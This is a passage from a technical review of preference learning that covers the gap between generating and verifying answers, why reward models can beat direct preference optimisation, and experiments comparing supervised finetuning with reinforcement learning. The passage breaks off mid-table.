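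Conversely, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, a 2025 study of reward models, proves that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. The proof concerns the reward that a policy implies under DPO, which depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability. Suppose a right answer and a wrong answer each start with a probability of one in a trillion, and training doubles the first and halves the second. The right answer's implied reward is now clearly higher, but the model will still produce that answer only about once in 500 billion attempts.

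The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is a classic hard problem in NP. After training, a model with about a billion parameters couldn't produce a single correct route, but it accurately told right routes from wrong ones. (Whether evaluators also need less data to learn than policies do is a separate, statistical question.)

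### Recognising facts

Davidson and colleagues tracked the gap between verifying and generating facts during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and finetuned eight open models on sentences stating them. At each stage, they tested whether the models could supply the answer, accept a correct one and reject a wrong one. The models learned to verify the facts before they learned to generate them, and when training moved on to other subjects, they lost the ability to generate them first.

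They saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.4, using real basketball scores. For games from around 2013, the model produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model judges each claim separately, with independent errors, the possible results are as follows.

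| The model accepts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only Alice's score | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score | 2.4% |
| Both | 9.6% |
| Neither | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one score, it is right 97% of the time. Comparing answers therefore works very well here, although the model produces a correct answer only about half the time.

Part of this advantage comes from the question being easier to guess. A guess at a basketball score is almost always wrong, while a guess at yes or no is right half the time. Averaged over right and wrong claims, the model's verdicts are 84% accurate, which is 68% of the way from guessing to perfection. That 68% still beats 50%, but by much less than 84% does. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of a judge who always gives the likelier verdict.

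Recognition can also fail where generation succeeds. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a model, if used as an evaluator, would reward outdated answers that it no longer gives. More reasoning before answering didn't close the gap in the commercial models the researchers tested.

### Checking proofs step by step

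Judging a mathematical proof is closer to finding every flaw. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by three leading models to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which required a proof or other open-ended answer. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it was badly justified or relied on an earlier mistake. The marking took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write one.

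The researchers then had 29 models mark the items. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect items. A verifier that approves everything therefore scores 50%.

| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
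| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 57.0 | 49.4 |

Even GPT-5 was much better at deciding whether a solution contained an error than at locating the first one. A verifier can reject a bad proof for the wrong reason and its verdict still counts as correct. GPT-5 located errors better (76.7%) when it had to mark every step than when it had to name only the first wrong one. Newer models are stronger, but verifiers now have to judge proofs written by those models.

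Weak verifiers erred mainly by approving incorrect steps. From the published scores, Llama 3.3 70B approved about 98% of correct steps and caught only 10% of incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 97% and caught 44%. In one example, another model accepted a general claim that the proof had established only at a single point, an error that a human marker noticed. The same difference between one case and all cases separates a counterexample from a proof. Giving the verifiers longer to reason helped, but taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgments barely did.

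Pandit and colleagues also had the three leading models grade their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had solved correctly, which the researchers took as a sign that verifying is easier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would get the same score for grading as for solving. To score higher at grading, a model only needs to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

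*Variation in Verification*, another 2025 study, also measures how often a verifier accepts correct solutions separately from how often it rejects incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning needs both, because scores from a verifier that approves nearly everything barely distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Two meanings of "generation-verification gap"

The generation-verification gap usually means the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Some papers, including the one that introduced the verification system Weaver, use the phrase for the share of questions on which a model produces a right answer but the verifier fails to pick one. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to each question. A single answer is right 40% of the time, at least one of the 100 is right on 80% of questions, and a verifier picks a right one on 65%. The gap in this second sense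 is 15 percentage points (80 minus 65). The verifier has also raised the model's accuracy by 25 points, from 40% to 65%, and this gain is the figure that bears on whether evaluation is easier. A better verifier shrinks the gap and increases the gain, so a paper that reports closing the gap may be describing a more useful evaluator.

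## Why learning a reward model first can beat learning the answers directly

A developer with a set of human comparisons can train the policy on them directly, as DPO does, or fit a reward model first and train the policy on its scores. The second method takes longer and adds no human judgments, yet it usually produces a better policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explained this with the idea that if good answers are easier to recognise than to produce, a reward model should be easier to learn than a policy.

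### Why the result is surprising

According to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it contains about its source. For example, if a thousand people voted on two summaries and a clerk kept only the totals, you couldn't learn anything about the voters from the totals that you couldn't also learn from the ballots.

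A reward model is computed from comparisons, so by the data processing inequality, fitting one can lose information about what people want but can't add any. The reward model can still make that information easier for a learner to use, just as a decrypted letter is easier to read than the encrypted letter and its key, even though it contains nothing more.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, both methods produce the same policy. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers and people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If we simplify by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability evenly, reinforcement learning makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. This gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The direct method treats the policy's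 log probabilities as the rewards, so the best fit has $\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(B) = \ln 3$, which again gives 0.75 and 0.25.

The general proof works in the same way. Any policy defines a reward for a whole answer,

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the reward model can represent exactly these functions, both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same one. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{r_\pi(x,y)}$. That policy is $\pi(y \mid x)$, which the direct method had already found.

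The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. The version with a KL penalty also assumes that the network can represent the best policies. But the proof holds for any number of comparisons, however narrow their range. Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the assumption that the two can represent the same functions seems roughly right. The difference between the methods in practice therefore needs another explanation.

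### Simple rewards and complicated behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives an older argument for learning rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from an expert's behaviour which reward the expert is pursuing. Ng and Russell considered the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

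Suppose a learner has a map of a maze with 400 cells, and the only reward is for reaching the exit. Describing the reward takes 8.6 bits, enough to pick out one cell of the 400, while describing a policy takes 800 bits, because it requires choosing one of four directions for every cell. A single successful path reveals the exit, but learning the directions separately requires examples from all over the maze.

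Once the learner knows the exit, it can calculate the shortest route from every cell without further examples. There are $4^{400}$ possible policies, but if a fixed rule breaks ties, only 400 of them are shortest-route policies, one for each possible exit. Learning the reward first limits the search to those 400. The reward is also easier to reuse, because blocking a passage makes many of the old directions wrong but doesn't move the exit.

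This argument assumes far fewer possible rewards than policies, which is true of the maze but not of a reward model built from the same network as the policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks could represent complicated ones. They list several theories of why this happens without choosing among them.

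### The summary experiments

To see whether the two methods differ in practice, Swamy and colleagues returned to summaries of Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and first trained each model by SFT on about 117,000 human-written summaries. They then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways:

- **Offline DPO** trained the policy directly on the comparisons.
- **Online DPO** first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO.

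Both methods used the DPO loss and the same settings, so a difference between training algorithms cannot explain the results. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The table shows how often it preferred the model's summary, as a percentage averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The figures come from the version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to a 2026 conference.

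| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT model beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. For the smaller model, online training after offline DPO added 9.6 points, while a second pass through the original comparisons added only 2.5. With 600 posts, the standard error of a single run's win rate is about 2 points, so the difference between 60.8 and 59.4 could easily be noise.

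Most of the improvement over SFT did not require a reward model: using the comparisons directly added about 24 points, and the reward model and new samples added about six more. Online training might have exploited quirks of GPT-4o's judgment, so Swamy and colleagues also measured how well each policy met the training objective, without GPT-4o, and online training still did better.

### Other explanations for the gap

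One possibility is that training on the policy's own text is valuable in itself. Tang and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 after testing other explanations. Swamy and colleagues objected that the labels on the new text come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy from that reward model without sampling any text. They also doubted the usual argument that on-policy training teaches a model to recover from its mistakes, since a language model can't delete what it has written. A model can correct itself in later text, but a summary of at most 53 tokens leaves little room for that. Their first objection is about the information available to the learner, so on-policy text could still help when data and computing are limited.

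Extra samples might instead make the best policy easier to find, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding summaries of the posts in the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data, but the win rate barely changed.

A reward model might also make better use of varied data than a policy can. The human comparisons included summaries from many models, so the researchers made a narrower dataset of pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. Offline DPO was now training on the SFT model's own summaries, so part of its disadvantage in the main experiment may have come from training on other models' text. This gives some support to Tang and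 colleagues.

Tajwar and colleagues argued that online training is better at maximising a learned reward when the highest-scoring answers are unlike those in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues pointed out that this explanation assumes reward models are better than policies at judging unfamiliar answers. To test the assumption, they compared an ordinary reward model with the rewards implied by policies' probabilities. The ordinary model was more accurate even on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, where the answers are familiar, so unfamiliar answers can't be the whole explanation. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

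### Answers missing from the comparisons

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, gave a different explanation based on coverage, which is how fully the training data includes the answers a policy might give. Suppose there are three possible answers. The SFT model gives the first two with probability almost 0.5 each and the third with probability 0.001. Every comparison in the dataset is between the first two, and people like them equally.

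DPO's loss on these comparisons depends only on how the probabilities of the first two answers change relative to each other. A policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 therefore fits the data as well as the SFT model does, although a fifth of its answers are of a kind that nobody has judged. In RLHF, the KL penalty averages over the policy's own answers, including the third, which is now 200 times as probable as under the SFT model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty for each such answer is $0.5 \ln 200$, or about 2.6 points.

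To state the general result, let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability a policy gives an answer and the probability the SFT model gives it. In the example, $C$ is 200. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the SFT model's answers, the policy's shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

For DPO, $C$ has to cover every policy that training might produce, while for RLHF it only has to cover policies within a limited KL divergence of the SFT model, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. The RLHF guarantee is therefore never worse than DPO's and may be much better.

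Song and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on fresh samples from the policy that needed no labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The models also stayed closer to the SFT model. This method still did worse than RLHF with PPO, but its gains show that part of the advantage of online training does not depend on rewards being simple.

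Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but don't think it explains all of it, partly because the gap remained when all their main runs used the same form of regularisation. This doesn't fully separate the explanations, because online DPO drew its pairs from the policy it was regularised towards, while the offline pairs came from many models. The same formula could therefore constrain the two policies to different degrees.

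### Narrowing the search

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that fitting a reward model narrows the search for a policy, as finding the exit does in the maze. A reward model only has to score finished answers. A policy has to choose each token according to everything that could follow it. With the same bonus for spreading probability as before, the best policy gives the next token $a$ after a prefix $s$ a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

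$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}.$$

Suppose an answer can start with word A or word B. A can lead to two answers, with rewards of 2 and 0, and B can lead to two answers with rewards of 1 each. $Q$ is 2.13 for A and 1.69 for B, so the policy should choose A 61% of the time. The reward model needs one score per answer, but the policy's first choice depends on all four scores. In a 53-token summary, the sum in $Q$ runs over an enormous number of possible endings. DPO's formula looks like the loss for a reward model, but DPO adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, so it has to learn $Q$.

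If people's standard for summaries is simple, the reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches every policy the network can represent. In learning theory, searching only the class that contains the right answer is called proper learning, and searching a larger class is called improper learning. A larger class contains more wrong policies that happen to fit the data, and ruling them out takes more comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly within the smaller class, provided that the reinforcement learning stage is exact and the simple rewards include the one implied by the chosen policy.

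This explanation is compatible with the data processing inequality. The reward model adds no information about people's preferences, but fitting it assumes that those preferences follow a simple rule. If the assumption is right, training gets better results from the same comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that the rule for judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

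### Two tasks where the advantage nearly vanished

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when producing an answer is no harder than judging it. Swamy and colleagues tested this by shortening the summaries to two words, so that writing one took almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one point.

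The other test used a more complicated scoring rule, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary matches a human-written reference, with the words in the same order. To score summaries correctly, a reward model would need the reference for each post, and a policy that had the reference could simply copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score in this test. Another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not already reached its limit.

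Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations could also account for them. Two-word summaries leave far fewer possible answers for the comparisons to miss, so coverage should also matter less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model didn't have access to the reference it was supposed to match, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help a policy under any of the explanations.

The researchers also reduced the comparison dataset to smaller and smaller fractions, and online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO. They predict that the gap would disappear with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the policy directly, but they saw no sign of this with the data they had. The gap was wider than the six points in the main comparison, so the evidence that online DPO does better is stronger than the evidence for how much better it does.

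### When a reward model is the weaker choice

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out when RLHF should do better than DPO and when it should do worse. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, the result depends on what the reward model and the policy can each represent.

| Can the reward model represent people's preferences? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Better method |
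|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either |

Experiments with GPT-2 Large tested three of these cases, limiting the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was limited, but worse when only the reward model was. DPO also did better when both were limited, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

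Shi and colleagues found that reward models have an advantage when data is limited, even when the reward model and the policy can both represent the right function. Suppose people's judgments depend on only $k$ of an answer's $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the best reward model shrinks roughly in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. The policy can't fully exploit this simple rule because its probabilities also depend on what the original model is likely to write next. If 50 features out of 1,000 matter, $k \ln d$ is about 345, so, ignoring constants, the reward model needs about a third as many comparisons as DPO. The proof covers only two-token answers, but in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models also learned more from small datasets than DPO did.

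*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* disputes that having to learn generation causes this difference. In the study's test with Hamiltonian cycles, the policy never produced a correct route, but the reward implied by the policy identified the right route in 99.3% of held-out pairs, slightly more than the ordinary reward model's 98.0%. If having to learn generation held the implied reward back, it should have done badly on this test.

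The study instead attributes the difference to exact wording. A policy's implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward for "I agree" can lower it for "certainly". An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which largely reflects meaning. The researchers trained both kinds of model on four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary model was always right, while the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed its ranking of almost every pair.

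With larger datasets, the ordinary models also did better on paraphrased and translated answers. On new subjects, such as mathematics after training on general chat, the implied rewards did as well or better. Sensitivity to wording could explain why ordinary reward models were more accurate in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. It less easily explains why that advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries, since the study's own proof shows the problem in single-token answers.

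### What this means for demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues' experiments compare two ways of using comparisons, both starting from an SFT model. They don't show whether a developer should buy comparisons or more demonstrations. They also cover only one kind of task, use models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and replace human judges with GPT-4o.

One of their theorems does concern demonstrations. In a method called SPIN, each demonstration is the preferred answer in a pair, and the model's own answer to the same prompt is the rejected one. This seems to add a judgment to every demonstration. But in a simplified version of SPIN, where the loss is linear in the difference between the two answers' rewards, the average update is exactly the same as in SFT. The part that pushes down the model's own answers averages to zero:

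$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

This is the policy gradient when every answer gets the same score. It doesn't distinguish the model's good answers from its bad ones, so generating text on-policy adds nothing by itself here.

However, a learner can look for a simple standard behind the demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied questions with many correct answers, where giving any one of them is enough. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each, and for each question the demonstrator picks evenly from some subset of the ten. There are 1,023 possible subsets for each question, and so about $10^{301}$ possible demonstrators, all following the same standard of correctness. To imitate the demonstrator exactly,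 a learner must work out which subsets they use, even though answers outside those subsets can also be correct.

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximising the probability of the demonstrations, as SFT does, can fail in such problems, even when the standard of correctness comes from a small set of possibilities. They give another algorithm that succeeds. If the demonstrator is always right, the number of demonstrations this algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible standards, however many correct answers each question has. The algorithm needs no comparisons, so part of RLHF's gain from a simple reward could in principle come from demonstrations alone.

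The guarantee is too weak to apply directly to large networks. Each parameter takes up to 32 bits to store, so a reward model with a billion parameters could represent as many as $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ standards. The proof would then require billions of demonstrations, unless the network is biased toward simple standards, as Swamy and colleagues assume.

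## Experiments comparing supervised finetuning with evaluator-based training

In theory, scoring a model's own answers should help more on some tasks than on others. Most experiments on this take an SFT model, train it further with an evaluator and report that it improved. The further-trained model has had more data, human time and compute than the SFT model. Its improvement shows that the extra training helped, but a developer also needs to know whether more demonstrations would have helped as much.

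A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and use the same prompts, data of similar quality, and the same number of hours of human work. Data quality matters because careful judgments may beat careless demonstrations regardless of which training method is better. Both methods would also use the same amount of computing, in training and when the finished model answers a user, and have settings such as the number of passes through the data tuned with equal care. None of the best-known experiments meets all these conditions.

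### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to Reddit users' summaries of their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

The two models' data was very different. Both learned from the Reddit users' summaries, but the RLHF model then also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. A perfect copy of the Reddit users would win about 50% of comparisons with them, so 43% is close to the most that copying these demonstrations could be expected to achieve. Better demonstrations would have raised that limit. To find out by how much, the researchers would have had to pay labelers to spend as long writing summaries as they had spent comparing them, which they called prohibitively expensive. (Wu and colleagues later compared the two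 uses of labeler time on passages from books.)

The RLHF models also took more computing to train, with reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model using about 320 GPU-days. They wrote longer summaries, which cover more of the post, and the extra length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over SFT. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred that model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries about 65% of the time.

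Stiennon and colleagues then had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles without further training. The table shows labelers' average ratings for overall quality. All the models in it have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Quality, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news articles | 300 | 5.40 |
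| The news site's own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| The article's first three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model nearly matched a model finetuned on news, while the SFT model trained on Reddit did much worse. This was early evidence that training on judgments carries over to new material better than supervised finetuning does. However, the best-rated summary was the start of the article, which suggests that labelers valued coverage highly. Judging by the measured relation between length and rating, the 48 extra characters in the RLHF model's summaries account for between a fifth and a half of its lead over the SFT model.

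### Answers from a web browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and quote passages, and its answers had to cite those quotations. It needed SFT first, because a pretrained model can't use the browser's commands without being trained on them. The researchers then fitted a reward model to comparisons and used it both for ordinary reinforcement learning and for best-of-$n$ selection, where the SFT model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

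In a comparison of 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained with supervised finetuning (SFT) alone 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the SFT model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 selection was hardly better than selection alone. Selection needs no further training of the policy, but it takes about 64 times as much computing per question, so only the 58% result comes from comparing models that use the same amount of computing to answer.

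The size of even this modest advantage depended on how well the SFT model was tuned. Nakano and colleagues first saw a larger gap between SFT and reinforcement learning, but much of it disappeared once they chose the SFT model's number of training epochs and sampling temperature more carefully. Without that tuning, they would have overestimated the benefit of reinforcement learning.

Nakano and colleagues also reported how long the work took, which allows a rough estimate of how the two methods would compare given equal human time. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, because a labeler had to check each answer's claims against its references. The 6,209 demonstrations therefore took about 1,550 hours. The 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model took about 2,670 hours, enough for about 10,700 more demonstrations.

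Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's score by 0.13, on a scale where a lead of 1 point means that people prefer an answer 73% of the time. The extra demonstrations would have made the dataset 2.7 times as large, or 1.44 doublings. If the trend had continued, the gain would have been

$$1.44 \times 0.13 \approx 0.19 \text{ points},$$

which corresponds to a preference of 55%. On the same scale, reinforcement learning gained 0.32 points and best-of-64 selection gained 0.75. More demonstrations would thus have provided over half of the benefit of reinforcement learning, but only a quarter of the benefit of selection. This extrapolates beyond the largest dataset that the researchers tested, so it is only a rough guide.

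People also preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to those of its own demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, but acknowledged that a model that imitates its demonstrators can also beat them by making fewer random errors.

### InstructGPT and its SFT baseline

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with other models on requests from OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over GPT-3 without finetuning, and 73% of the time over the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The second figure is the relevant one here, because the first also includes the effect of the demonstrations.

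The InstructGPT model began as the SFT model, but its training also used the labelers' rankings, more prompts and far more compute for finetuning. Ouyang and colleagues didn't report how many hours labelers spent on each kind of data. The 73% therefore measures the value of adding judgments and reinforcement learning to a fixed set of demonstrations, but doesn't show how a larger set would have compared.

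The SFT baseline was stronger because the researchers trained it for 16 passes through the data. Its loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual measure, indicated overfitting after one pass, but labelers' ratings kept improving with more. The two measures probably disagreed because held-out loss measures how well the model predicts one contractor's exact words. A model can put too much probability on its own wording, which raises the loss, while its most probable answers get better.

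Ouyang and colleagues chose the SFT version that scored best under the reward model. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have given them a worse SFT model and a bigger apparent gain from RLHF. Their choice was good practice, but the reward model was trained on human comparisons, so the baseline already depended partly on that data.

The choice of demonstrations also made a large difference. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons, respectively, with the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts. The public collections consisted mostly of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

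### A thousand good demonstrations

Suitable demonstrations can beat unsuitable ones even when there are only 13,000 of them against a million, and in 2023 Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta argued that a still smaller set might be enough. For LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", they finetuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65%.

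*LIMA* argues that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so finetuning mainly has to teach it the form of a good answer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT in this view as a "format teacher".

LIMA shows that a developer can get a useful assistant from very few demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about the value of RLHF, because the models LIMA was compared with had different pretraining. A fair test would have applied RLHF to LIMA and measured the change. The headline figures also count ties together with wins for LIMA, and people clearly preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases.

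### When the rules change

Chu and colleagues controlled more of these conditions. They first applied SFT to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads both text and images. From that checkpoint, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning on scores from a program, using the same amount of compute for each.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the model saw four playing cards and had to combine their numbers into an equation that equaled 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the second task, the model followed written directions through real city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The researchers also changed the tasks' appearance by switching from black to red cards and from New York to other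 cities.

| Change between training and test | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, streets as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
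| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The figures are percentages correct, counted per step for the two rows with new direction words. Every result improved with reinforcement learning and got worse with more SFT. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is what one would expect if the model kept answering "north" when it had to choose between left and right.

It isn't obvious why scores should prevent this, because every training prompt stated the same rule, and a model could have ignored it without penalty under either method. A probable explanation is that SFT keeps raising the probability of the demonstrated words even when the model already answers correctly. Under reinforcement learning, a prompt that the model always gets right produces no advantage and so almost no further change.

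The experiment controls fairly for the starting model and compute, but it compares reinforcement learning with an SFT model trained past its best point. The shared checkpoint beat the final SFT model in all six rows, so a developer who tested on a changed rule would have stopped SFT at that checkpoint. Demonstrations covering several rules would also have been a useful control, because ignoring the prompt would then have raised the loss.

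Part of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from practice at revising answers. During training, a program identified errors in each attempt and let the model try again. Accuracy under the new card values rose by 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round and the same amount of computation. Without the chance to revise, the experiment would have given much weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

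Reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT preceded it. Without any, every run on the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract an equation. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could no longer restore performance under the new rule.

### Forgetting old skills

Finetuning on one task can also damage a model's performance on others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget after supervised finetuning and after reinforcement learning. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a score of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

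They tuned the models unusually carefully, training dozens with different settings and keeping, for each method, those with the best trade-offs between the new task and the old ones. For the language models, the old tasks were six standard tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and other skills. As reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task, results on the old ones hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses elsewhere, most of all in mathematics.

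Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the finetuned model had moved from the original, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence on the new task's prompts. To study this, they trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, both "4" and "8" were correct.

Suppose the original network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2 and "7" with probability 0.2, and that only "7" is wrong. The table shows three ways the network could change so that it always answers correctly.

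| New behaviour | Probability of "4" | Probability of "8" | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the wrong answer, keep the proportions | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Copy a demonstrator who always writes "4" | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Copy a demonstrator who always writes "8" | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

The first row is the smallest possible change. Let $p$ be the original model's probability of answering correctly, and let $q^*$ be the policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the right ones. Any policy $q$ that is always right satisfies

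$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \ln p,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The last term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero only when $q = q^*$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training ends at the always-right policy closest to the original. SFT ends wherever the demonstrations are, which may be much further away.

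In the digit experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained at most 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it. With the language models, the divergence explained 71%. The researchers didn't know why a larger divergence on one task should damage performance on another, and they hadn't tested much larger models.

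### The method or the text

If forgetting is caused by how far training moves a model from its starting point, SFT should do as well as reinforcement learning when its training answers keep that distance small. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the labels that required the smallest change, and SFT on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

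Shenfeld and colleagues next asked whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains the model on its own text or because it also uses wrong answers. Lai and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the wrong answers were responsible. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two factors on the chemistry questions.

| Answers used in training | The model's own text | Text from elsewhere |
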